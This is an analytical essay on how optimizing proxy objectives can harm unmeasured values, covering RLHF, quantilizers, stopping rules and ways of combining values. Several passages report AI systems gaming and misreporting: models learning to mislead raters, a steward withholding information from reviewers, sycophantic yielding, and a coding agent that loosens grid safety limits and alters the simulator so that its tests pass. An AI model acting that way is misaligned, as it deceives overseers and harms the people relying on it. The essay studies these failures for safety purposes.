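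People's ratings often become one more indicator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect ratings of a system's answers and train it to produce answers that people would rate highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this a proxy objective, because the method assumes that what paid raters reward in a controlled setting matches what later users want. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval substantially raised approval but barely raised correctness. If a steward learns from people's decisions to approve or reject its annual reports, the reports could likewise win more approval without becoming much more correct.

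Ratings can also be poor evidence even before anyone trains on them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that, in a collection of ratings called PRISM, people's ratings of identical content spanned the entire scale. It suggests that raters may have no real preference about routine answers, and that the order of the questions can affect what they choose. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which didn't report how much their raters agreed. These findings concern quick judgments of text, and residents who have watched their council for ten years probably have more settled preferences. Asking the same reviewers twice, some weeks apart, would show whether they do.

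The choice of reviewers matters too. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that ratings can play, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. If developers treat ratings as evidence, they should choose raters who know the subject. For example, to find out whether a language is dying, people should ask its speakers and teachers rather than hold a national vote, because most voters would never have heard the language.

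Even knowledgeable reviewers depend on what they are shown. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human sees every past state of the world, but an AI steward's reviewers would see reports, many of them written by the steward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a robot that expects people to rewrite its objective might withhold information so that they keep the old one. If the steward chose which towns the reviewers visited, they would learn little beyond what its own figures showed. People could choose the towns at random, arrive unannounced, and let residents contact the reviewers directly.

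Questioning the steward may not help much either. An AI system that changes its answer when people challenge it may have found a mistake, or it may have learned to give way. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the two look the same from outside, although the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST treat human oversight as a primary safety mechanism. A steward that restored a council's funding as soon as a reviewer objected would look well supervised, but it would also cut a useful clinic if the reviewer objected to that.

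Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a robot's willingness to ask for human input could be evidence about its values, and that this sign might be harder to fake. If people replace a robot's chosen action with their own, a robot that shares their values loses little, while one with different values loses more. Reviewers would have to look at which decisions the robot brought to them and which it made alone, not just count its requests, because a badly aligned robot could ask only about matters on which it already agrees with people.

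They also describe a drawback of well-informed reviewers, drawing on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. The model distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. An agent has less reason to investigate a question if the principal knows enough to overrule it. A principal can therefore sometimes get better work by staying uninformed, because the agent can trust that nobody will interfere. But people who stayed uninformed about an AI steward would not know when to use their right to switch it off.

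## The case for limiting the optimizer instead

If people can't be sure they will notice when a steward starts to do harm, they could limit its search from the start so that it never finds the states in which unmeasured values collapse. On this view, the number of indicators matters less than how hard the steward optimizes them. In the recommender system, for example, a robot whose proxy included only two of the four attributes would have done as well as one with all four if it had stopped when true value peaked.

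### How much a proxy has to convey

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the AI system achieves them. A dashboard of life expectancy, income and literacy is one such objective. These objectives are attractive because designers can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they also leave the system free to use methods that nobody imagined.

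Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software of a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. To keep passing the tests, it changes the simulator. The tests were a second indicator, but they gave no protection because the agent could alter them. Designers can usually fix a failure once they have found it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

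Marklund and colleagues model an agent that builds a proxy from a message people send it about their preferences. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy score. They measure in bits how much the proxy reveals about true value, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The proxy can't carry more bits about true value than the message contained.

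Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about the world or about people's preferences acts more or less at random, like a robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The best such an agent can achieve is the contemporary value, which is roughly the value of the world before anyone deployed AI. An agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal would rearrange everything to suit that goal. The best expected result from an arbitrary goal is the primordial value, which they expect to be close to zero. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold between the two values. The danger therefore comes from competence, since an incompetent agent stays near the contemporary value.

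Theorem 1 gives the least information that a proxy must carry if the agent's expected result is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the attainability of the easiest outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent aiming for exactly that outcome could bring it about, averaged over the ways the world might be. *D* measures how far the threshold is from the primordial value, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The proxy must contain enough bits of information to specify a safe outcome, and also alternatives in case that outcome is impossible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the list of alternatives needs about a billion entries.

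Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, the sum used in the formula, is 0.001. Then *D* is about 4 bits, and if *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits.

On this account, each new indicator helps, but far too little. An indicator defined in a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, adds at most 24,000 bits. A dashboard of 31 such indicators has at most 744,000 bits, and reaching 4 billion would take about 167,000 of them. Marklund and colleagues estimate that far more bits are needed. They suppose that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and multiply this by millions or billions.

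### Whether the requirement is really that large

The estimate of terabytes looks too high even within the theory behind it, because identifying a safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing it in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to identify one, however long its description. Terabytes are necessary only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, which they may be, since most ways of arranging the world would include no living people.

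A more serious problem is that Theorem 1 treats the value of each outcome as independent of the values of all the others. An agent that learned people dislike a flood in one valley would learn nothing about whether they dislike a flood in the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their Theorem 2 sorts outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the attainability of the easiest group.

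They argue that this hardly reduces the requirement, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, an agent can bring about either every outcome in a group or none of them, and *p* doesn't change. This seems doubtful. Two futures in which a town keeps its council might differ only in whether it rains next Tuesday, and a steward that can't control the weather could bring about at most one of them. Any exact future is nearly impossible to produce, but the steward could almost certainly produce some future in which the council still meets. If *p* were 0.9 for the easiest group, the requirement in the example would fall from 4 billion bits to fewer than five.

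Marklund and colleagues could reply that all outcomes in a group must be equally good, and that "the council still meets" doesn't qualify because it includes futures in which half the town is starving. Groups whose outcomes are alike in everything people care about would be much narrower and harder to attain. The size of the requirement therefore depends on how far a judgment about one outcome carries over to others. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of this question to future work.

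Two other assumptions matter for a steward. The first is that what people want is independent of what is attainable. But people formed their wants in the world they live in, so an agent could learn something about those wants by studying that world. The second is that the proxy is fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect people to do better if they keep updating the proxy, but they don't establish when updating would prevent catastrophe. Their bound also doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as a rule against closing a council without a vote.

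### Why a little optimization can help

The same model gives a more hopeful result for weak optimizers. Marklund and colleagues start with an agent that chooses at random among the best uninformed courses of action, then let the proxy tilt its choices slightly, with a parameter setting the strength of the tilt. According to their Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law), for any nonzero amount of information, some proxy and some strength of tilt give a better expected result than the contemporary value. The only substantial condition is that some of the uninformed options sometimes turn out better than others.

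The proof uses a proxy that is almost entirely noise, plus a tiny fraction of true value. A small tilt towards what this proxy favours is slightly more likely to help than to hurt, because the noise has no direction on average. A strong tilt would select options mainly for their noise.

Theorem 3 does not give the size of the gain, which could be negligible, or a way to find the right strength. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so people might still choose an unsuitable one. To limit an AI system in practice, Marklund and colleagues mention keeping its behavior close to that of a base policy and stopping its training early. Other researchers have worked out guarantees for both.

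### Choosing at random among good ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The agent starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*.

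For example, a steward might consider the budgets that human officials could plausibly write. With *q* at 1%, it keeps the highest-scoring 1% of them and draws one at random. This makes no budget more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a draw from all the officials' budgets, so the expected harm is also at most 100 times as great. In general, the limit is 1/*q*. If one in a million of the officials' budgets would ruin the country, the steward has at most a one in ten thousand chance of picking a ruinous one. A maximizer would certainly pick a ruinous budget if it had the highest score.

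This limit holds whatever the dashboard leaves out, so it does not depend on the number of indicators. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score.

A lower *q* gives better scores but weaker protection. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee by splitting true performance into a visible score and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and ordinary behavior loses an average of *k* on it, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected score minus *k*/*q*. The scores in the table are invented, with *k* set to 1.

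| Fraction kept (*q*) | Expected score | Guaranteed true performance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 20 | 19 |
| 50% | 30 | 28 |
| 25% | 34 | 30 |
| 10% | 38 | 28 |
| 1% | 45 | −55 |

The guarantee is best at 25%, but people could work this out only if they knew how much ordinary behavior costs in unmeasured values.

The guarantee is weaker against neglect that is already common. If one official budget in a hundred closes the town councils to pay for clinics, those budgets could make up the entire top 1%, and the steward would be certain to close the councils. A quantilizer is therefore better at avoiding unusual disasters than at protecting small languages, which officials often neglect.

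Applying the limit to each decision separately also weakens it. Suppose ruin takes two separate decisions, each of which officials would make one time in a thousand. If the steward applies a *q* of 1% to the whole plan, the chance of ruin is at most one in ten thousand. If it applies the same *q* to each decision, each bad decision can have a probability of one in ten, and the chance of ruin can rise to one in a hundred. Over a long series of daily decisions, the limit soon stops protecting against ruin.

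Carey shows that the guarantee also fails if the hidden part can be positive without limit. Ordinary behavior could then look harmless on average because a few wonderful plans make up for some ruinous ones, and the quantilizer might keep the ruinous plans without the wonderful ones. In that case, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when the real aim was to hop far, and the robot that maximized this score leaned over and fell. The maximizer did badly on the real aim in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But they clearly outperformed imitation only in the hopping task, with *q* at 1%. In a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey notes that real quantilizers learn from a sample of demonstrations and only approximate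 the ideal one.

### Stopping before the score peaks

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied how proxies fail in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent walks to a goal. They gave each world a random true reward, then made proxies by mixing it in varying proportions with another random reward. As the agent optimized these proxies harder, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rest showed no such fall, but all the proxies were blends of two rewards rather than lists of indicators that leave some values out.

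The paper explains the fall by representing every possible behavior as a point in a region with flat walls. Each reward is a direction in this region, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. For example, an agent might be walking in a walled field where its score rises towards the east and true value rises towards the north-east, 45 degrees away. Walking east raises both. The agent then hits a wall and follows it south-east, moving 0.6 metres east and 0.8 metres south for each metre it walks. The score still rises, by 0.6 per metre instead of 1, but true value now falls by 0.14 per metre.

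Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring true value during training. People set an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and true value. They stop the agent when its score gain per unit of change in behavior falls below sin θ times the unobstructed rate. For a limit of 45 degrees, sin θ is about 0.71, so the agent in the field stops as soon as it reaches the wall.

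The rule assumes the worst about the direction in which true value rises. If true value rose towards the south-east, which is also 45 degrees from east, walking along the wall would raise it by 0.99 per metre, but the agent would still stop. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to true value.

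More indicators can therefore let an optimizer continue for longer. Suppose 100 values count equally and don't overlap, so each is a separate direction. If the proxy includes *k* of them, sin θ is the square root of 1 − *k*/100. With four measured, the steward has to stop once its score rises at less than 98% of the unobstructed rate. With 31 it can continue until the rate drops to 83%, and with 99 until it drops to 10%. On this calculation, using many indicators and limiting optimization together works better than doing either alone.

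But people have to know θ, and if they set it too low, the agent may do as much damage as one with no limit. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expensive evaluations of true value, such as expert judgment. This might work for a chatbot's answers. For a steward, the experts would need some idea of how many values the dashboard leaves out, and nobody knows that.

### Penalizing departures from a trusted policy

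*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts with the reason people choose a proxy. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so a designer might train self-driving cars to raise average speed. In a simulation, cars trained this way blocked the on-ramps of a highway. Traffic on the highway flowed freely, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps, so higher speed had gone with shorter journeys until the cars began to optimize speed.

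Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score when the system's behavior departs from that of a trusted base policy, such as typical human driving. They prove that the gain in true value over the base policy, in standard deviations, is at least

(*G* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*

where *G* is the gain in the proxy in standard deviations, *r* is the correlation between proxy and true value under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the system has moved from the situations and actions typical of that policy. Suppose *r* is 0.8. If the proxy rises by 0.9 with χ² at 1, true value is certain to rise by at least 0.375. If the system goes further and raises the proxy by 1.5 with χ² at 9, the formula gives −0.375, so people might be worse off than under the base policy.

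The penalty's effect depends on what it compares. Chatbot developers usually penalize differences in each choice the system makes. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a system could give only slightly less insulin at each step and still push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare the situations the system ends up in as well as its actions. For a steward that cuts language teaching slightly every year, this would mean comparing the country after fifty years as well as each budget.

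The table gives the true reward in three of their simulations. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale. The penalty here covers both situations and actions.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward as the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Diabetes care | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

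In traffic and diabetes care, the penalty avoided disaster and still achieved about 85% of the possible improvement. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy omitted the political cost of some decisions, it achieved only 11%. These figures slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and people with only a proxy couldn't select it that way. In their theory, the recommended strength depends on *r*, which is hard to estimate for values that nobody measures.

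The guarantee applies only if the system stays in situations that the base policy also reaches. No trusted policy has run a civilization without disease or scarcity, so a steward that stayed within the guarantee could do little that people haven't already done. The theorem provides a way to check whether a given gain in the proxy is large enough to be safe, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

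Laidlaw and colleagues mention another option, impact regularization, which penalizes a system for the changes it makes to its surroundings. This could protect a value without naming it, since ending a language is a large change whether or not an indicator records it. But people have to choose a baseline for measuring change. If the baseline is a world in which the steward does nothing, the loss of a language that was already dying may count as no change, while curing a common disease counts as an enormous one. Taylor suggested a narrower version for quantilizers, which requires low impact only within a chosen domain, but people would then have to know which domain needs protecting.

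### Competitors who do not hold back

Each of these limits gives up some benefit. Marklund and colleagues expect much of the benefit of very capable AI to come from doing things that people don't know how to do, and limits that keep a system close to ordinary behavior rule out many of those things. A society might accept slower progress in medicine in exchange for safety, as long as nobody else gained an advantage by refusing to do the same.

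Suppose two provinces use the recommender system's proxy of revenue and engagement quality. One stops its system at the best point, where the proxy score is 10 and the true value is 20. The other lets its system run to the end, where the proxy score and the true value are both 14.1. Anyone comparing the two by proxy score will choose the unrestrained system because it appears 41% better.

The pressure is greater between countries, because income can pay for weapons. A country that restrained its steward might lose a war to one that did not, and so lose everything the restraint had protected. Governments could agree on limits, but they would have to inspect the systems directly, because a modest score might come from restraint or from poor performance.

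One more indicator would change the comparison between the two provinces, though. If people also counted content diversity, which neither system targeted, the restrained system would score 15 and the other 14.1.

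## How much harm one missing value or wrong weight does

How much harm a missing value does depends on how low it can fall and how it combines with the other values, so supporters and critics of broad dashboards can each be right in some cases. Both can agree that no list of indicators will ever be complete. A supporter might still expect a dashboard that covers 99% of what people value to be about 99% safe, while a critic might expect the missing 1% to ruin the rest.

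### One attribute missing out of a hundred

Suppose people value 100 attributes of the world. Keeping an attribute at level *s* takes 2^*s* units of a shared budget of 200, so each extra level takes twice as much as the one before. If true value is the sum of the attributes, the best state has every attribute at 1, which uses the whole budget and has a value of 100. A steward starts from this state and maximizes the sum of the 99 attributes that people measure. It cuts the hundredth to its lowest possible level and uses the freed budget to raise the others.

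| Floor of the missing attribute | Each measured attribute | Measured total | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 0 | 1.007 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| −10 | 1.014 | 100.4 | 90.4 |
| −100 | 1.014 | 100.4 | 0.4 |
| −1,000 | 1.014 | 100.4 | −899.6 |

The supporter is right if the floor is 0, where people lose 0.3% of what they could have had, and the critic is right if the floor is −1,000. An attribute at −10 takes up about a thousandth of a unit of budget, so pushing it down to −1,000 improves the steward's score by less than a thousandth of a point, while people lose 990 points.

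Now suppose true value is the product of the 100 attributes. The best state again has every attribute at 1 and is worth 1. With a floor of 0, the steward ends in the same state as when value was a sum, but that state is now worth 0. The dashboard reads the same in both cases, so people couldn't use it to tell whether value is a sum or a product.

Counting attributes can also make a dashboard look more complete than it is. Suppose value is a weighted sum, and the hundredth attribute, which the dashboard omits, has eleven times the weight of any other. The dashboard then covers 99 of the 100 attributes but only 90% of the total weight. The best state is worth 132.9, and with a floor of 0 the steward still ends at 99.7, a loss of 25%.

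### Neth's balance conditions

Neth asks what has to be true for maximizing a proxy to do harm. He thinks compactness, the condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, is both too weak and too strong.

His example has two attributes, happiness and beauty. They cost the same as the attributes above, the budget is 20, and neither can go below 0. If both start at 2, the total is 4. An optimizer that pursues only happiness raises happiness to 4.25 and lets beauty fall to 0, so people end up slightly better off. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees disaster only if the floor is low enough, and this floor is too high. If both attributes had started at 3, the same optimizer would have lowered the total from 6 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether people end up better or worse off.

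To show that compactness is also too strong, Neth uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total into a number between 0 and 1, which limits how low the score can go. Every state keeps its place in the ranking, and an optimizer that pursues only happiness still leaves people with no beauty, but compactness now fails. It seems odd for a condition about harm to depend on how people assign numbers to the same ranking.

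Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in every possible state that maximizes true value, at least one unmeasured attribute is above its floor. Theorem 1 shows that fully maximizing the proxy leaves every unmeasured attribute at its floor, so under Minimal Balance the result can't maximize true value. He argues heuristically for the condition by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed pot, some of whom the proxy doesn't represent. A good settlement would presumably give something to at least one of those unrepresented people.

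Minimal Balance assumes very little about true value, since people need to agree only on which state or states are best and don't have to rank the others. But meeting the condition doesn't show that the loss is large. It holds even in the example with 100 attributes and a floor of 0, where the loss is 0.3%.

Actual Balance compares the result of maximizing the proxy with the present instead of with the best state. It requires that some unmeasured attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy must then leave people worse off than they started. The university department that counts its publications, for example, might accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them, but no number of papers would make up for all of them being worthless. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states,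 and it also applies to a proxy that does harm from the start.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. He mentions Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence until you know why someone put it there. But a well-rounded world can still be far from the best one. Suppose value is a sum, the floor is 0, and every attribute starts at 0.99, so the world is worth 99. A steward that maximizes 99 of the attributes raises true value to 99.7. With a sum, then, Actual Balance holds only if the world is already within 0.3% of the best possible state. If value is a product, Actual Balance holds in any world where every attribute is above 0. So its plausibility depends on whether value is a sum or a product, which is what the two sides disagree about.

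The condition is also stricter than its conclusion requires. It considers states where one attribute has collapsed and everything else is ideal, but an optimizer pushes all the unmeasured attributes down together. The conclusion therefore holds if every state with all the unmeasured attributes at their floors is worse than today's. Whether that is true depends partly on the number of indicators. In the example with a sum and a floor of 0, fully optimizing 4 attributes produces a world with a value of 18.8. The value is 64.5 with 31 attributes, 97.0 with 90, and 99.7 with 99. A society that starts at 80 would lose heavily with the steward's original 4 indicators and gain with 90.

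Neth also defines two measures of harm. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best possible state minus the value of the state where the proxy is highest. Actual proxy loss is the value of the present state minus the value of the state where the proxy is highest. The table gives both for a world where every attribute starts at 0.99 and people measure 99 of them.

| How value combines | Floor | Value at the start | Value at the end | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
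|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 99 | 99.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Sum | −1,000 | 99 | −899.6 | 999.6 | 998.6 |
| Product | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |

Minimal Balance guarantees that the ideal loss is positive, and Actual Balance guarantees the same for the actual loss. A negative actual loss, as in the first row, means the proxy did some good. The ideal loss is also the most that people should give up to replace the proxy with true value, if they can measure what they give up in the same units. A better dashboard is therefore worth at most 0.3 units in the first row, but almost any sacrifice in the second.

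### Whether human values are more like a sum or a product

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how good the long-term future could be, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that value may work like a product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their view, a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could one of happy, varied drones engineered by somebody else. They give the example of a person with good health, close friends and enough money, whom severe depression alone can leave much less well off than the luckiest people.

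Their toy model draws each factor at random between 0 and 1 and multiplies the results. With five factors, a future better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48, while one better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, about 7% as much. Adding a factor halves the average product but leaves the average of the factors at one half.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the essay series, objects that the factors can't go below zero, although a future full of suffering could be worse than no future. For a steward, a product can therefore represent the loss of everything good but not the creation of something terrible. The sum with a floor of −1,000 represents the second danger better. The response also calculates that, with hundreds of factors, the average future might have about 10^−20 of the value of a near-best one. The writer takes this as a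 reason to work on improving the future. It could also be a reason to doubt the model, because the present world does badly on many things people care about, yet most people don't think it is nearly worthless.

Moorhouse and MacAskill would accept part of that. They point out that, on many moral views, the present world already contains a catastrophe, such as factory farming, abortion, extreme inequality or the loss of faith, and so falls far short of what it could be. That makes large losses from a single flaw seem less strange, though someone can think that something has gone badly wrong and still think that most of the rest has value.

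The size of the loss also depends on the scale people use for value. Suppose the missing attribute can fall only to 0.5. If value is the product of the 100 attributes, it drops from 1 to 0.76. If value is the hundredth root of that product, it drops from 1 to 0.997. Both formulas rank every state in the same order, so we can't tell from the ranking alone whether people lost 24% or 0.3%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to compare the value of futures. By their definition, a near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and early extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. Few people would risk extinction at even odds to save small languages, so by this measure a world without small languages keeps more than half its value. Far more people might take the gamble if the certain future had nobody conscious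 in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own view isn't intuitively obvious on this scale, because it implies preferring a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to many futures that seem wonderful.

Human values are probably partly like a sum and partly like a product. A few things, such as consciousness or freedom from constant pain, seem necessary for the rest to be worth much, and many others add to a good life. One way to model this is to sort the 100 attributes into ten groups of ten and make true value the product of the ten group averages. Within a group, one attribute can partly replace another, but no group can replace another group. The best state again has every attribute at 1 and is worth 1.

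Suppose people measure 90 of the 100 attributes, the steward maximizes the sum of those 90, and each unmeasured attribute falls to 0. The final state is worth 0.74 if the ten unmeasured attributes come from ten different groups, but 0 if they make up one whole group. So people who want a safe dashboard should check that it covers every kind of thing people can't do without before they add a fifth indicator for health, though they would still have to know what those kinds are.

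### Small disagreements in a few states

A proxy can be wrong in ways other than leaving something out, and the size of an error in its description doesn't determine how much harm the proxy does. The research note *Formalizing the fragility of values* says that small changes to a description of human values usually have small effects, but that putting a minus sign in front of the description, which barely changes it, produces the worst possible result.

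If the proxy is nearly right in every state, maximizing it is guaranteed to lose little. Suppose true value runs from 0 to 1 and the proxy is never off by more than 0.05. Maximizing the proxy then loses at most 0.1, which happens when the proxy scores the best state 0.05 too low and the chosen state 0.05 too high. But nobody can check every state a steward might bring about, so people would check a sample and accept some errors.

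In Cross and colleagues' railway example, a system agreed with people about three of four switch settings but preferred a train crash. They also studied how much such checks can prove. They model an optimizer as anything that shifts probability towards the states it scores highest, until nearly all the probability lies on states that score close to its maximum. A proxy is catastrophic if every such optimizer, from every starting point, brings expected true value down to that of the worst state. They also define partial catastrophe, in which expected true value ends at or below some chosen level.

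Their first framework covers worlds with a limited number of states. The system got one of the railway's four switch settings wrong, or a quarter of them. But a junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, and getting just one wrong could be enough to cause a crash.

People are safer if several different outcomes would fully satisfy them. Suppose they rate ten states out of 100 as perfect and give at least three different ratings overall. A catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about all ten perfect states and at least one more, so a test that tolerates errors in fewer than 11 states will reject it. But the test could still pass a dangerous proxy. A proxy that gives the top rating to the ten perfect states and also to the worst state is wrong about only one state. It doesn't count as catastrophic, because some optimizers would pick a perfect state while others would pick the worst one.

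The second framework describes the world with a fixed list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a closed space. True value now varies smoothly, and the test allows for small errors. It might pass a system if the chance of finding a difference of more than 0.1 at a randomly sampled state is below 1%. Cross and colleagues prove that however strict these two limits are, short of perfection, some catastrophic proxy can pass.

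To build one, they take true value and add a thin spike at the worst state, giving it the top score. They add a thin dip somewhere else to keep the scale running from 0 to 1, and lower the other high scores slightly. If the spike and the dip each cover 0.4% of the states that the test samples, large disagreements turn up less than 1% of the time. A weak optimizer would hardly be affected by a spike this thin, but a strong enough one would end up on it.

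### A complete list with the wrong weights

In their third framework, the AI system's score includes every attribute people care about. The score rises whenever one attribute improves and the others stay the same, but the system may make different trade-offs between attributes than people would.

A complete list gives some protection because the system ends up on the efficient frontier, the set of states in which nobody can improve one attribute without making another worse. Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible states are bounded, the worst complete proxy leads to the worst state on this frontier. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible with the cheapest ingredients is efficient, so the system could still sacrifice all satisfaction.

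The next table has two attributes, *a* and *b*. Their squares can add up to at most 100, neither can be negative, and true value is 2*a* + *b*.

| Proxy | *a* | *b* | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*a* + *b* (correct) | 8.94 | 4.47 | 22.4 | 0% |
| *a* + *b* | 7.07 | 7.07 | 21.2 | 5% |
| *a* + 2*b* | 4.47 | 8.94 | 17.9 | 20% |
| *a* + 10*b* | 1.00 | 9.95 | 11.9 | 47% |
| *b* only | 0 | 10 | 10 | 55% |

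Leaving *a* out is the extreme case of giving it too little weight, and the loss grows gradually as its weight falls toward zero. People who didn't know which attribute mattered more and weighted them equally would lose only 5%, while people who got the weights backwards would lose 20%.

These losses are moderate because the frontier is curved, so each additional unit of one attribute requires giving up more of the other. If the budget were *a* + *b* ≤ 10, maximizing the proxy *a* + 2*b* would put everything into *b*. People would get 10 instead of a possible 20, a 50% loss from the same mistake. Weights matter most when resources, such as money, move easily from one use to another.

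A bad enough weight can do far more harm than an omission. In the example with 100 attributes, a sum and a floor of 0, suppose people measure all 100 but give one twice its proper weight. True value ends at 99.6, slightly lower than if they had left that attribute out. If they double the weights of half the attributes, it ends at 91.5. If they give one attribute 101 times its proper weight, the steward puts everything it can into that attribute, the other 99 fall to 0, and true value ends at 6.7. Adding indicators could not have prevented this, because people were already measuring all 100 attributes.

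Even then, the result usually isn't the worst possible. Cross and colleagues show that a complete proxy can reach the worst state only if that state is on the efficient frontier, which means there must be no way to make one attribute worse and leave the others alone. They describe such situations as possible but not very natural. In most real situations, wasting resources would make the result still worse, and a steward with a complete list has no reason to waste anything. This protection doesn't hold when the list is incomplete and the missing attribute can fall very low.

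### How likely such proxies are

These three results show that harmful proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one, as Cross and colleagues note. To calculate that likelihood, they would need a probability for every proxy that training might produce.

There is some reason to expect training to favour simple proxies. A proxy that matches human judgment everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst possible state is more complicated than one without the spike, so it might be unlikely to arise by accident. But measured simplicity depends on the reference computer used, and a different computer can make the same proxy seem either likely or extremely unlikely. Cross and colleagues therefore say they would need a stronger assumption about what training favours.

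Even without such an estimate, there is some reason to worry, because an optimizer seeks out the states its proxy scores highest. Suppose a proxy covers a million states, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of mistakenly scoring above all the others. The expected number of mistakes is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Someone visiting states at random would almost never find a mis-scored state, but an optimizer would go straight to it. That state would probably be an ordinary one, not the worst, and errors in a real proxy wouldn't be independent. Still, a test on random samples can seriously understate how much a proxy's errors matter.

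Wrong weights seem much more likely than spikes, because every dashboard has to weight its values somehow and nobody knows how much literacy is worth compared with clean air. In these examples, roughly right weights do limited harm. The disastrous results came from a weight a hundred times too high or from a spike that someone designed. A missing value, however, can be disastrous with only a low floor and a strong optimizer.

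### Averages and minimum levels

People can also choose a rule for combining indicators that makes it harder to sacrifice one for another. The UN Development Programme's Human Development Index combines scores for health, education and income. Until 2010 it used the ordinary average of the three scores. Since then it has used the geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

Suppose one country scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three indicators, and another scores 0.7 on all three. Both have an ordinary average of 0.7, but their geometric means are 0.62 and 0.7, so the uneven country ranks lower. The geometric mean also rises most for each point added to the lowest score, so a government that wanted to improve its ranking would gain most by raising that score.

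The geometric mean protects against bad weights by penalizing extreme choices. In the example where *a* + *b* can be at most 10 and true value is 2*a* + *b*, a steward that maximizes the geometric mean sets both to 5, which is worth 15. The correct weights would have given 20 and the reversed weights only 10, so people give up some possible gain to avoid the worst choice. If instead the squares of *a* and *b* can add up to at most 100, the geometric mean gives the same result as equal weights, which is 5% below the best possible value.

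A geometric mean also removes one way of setting weights by accident. Measuring income in hundreds of dollars instead of thousands makes it weigh ten times as much in an ordinary average, but doesn't change the ranking under a geometric mean. The choice of zero does affect the ranking, because any score of zero makes the whole index zero. Someone has to make a value judgment about what level of schooling or income is as bad as having none of the other things. The geometric mean also doesn't work for things that can be worse than zero, such as pain.

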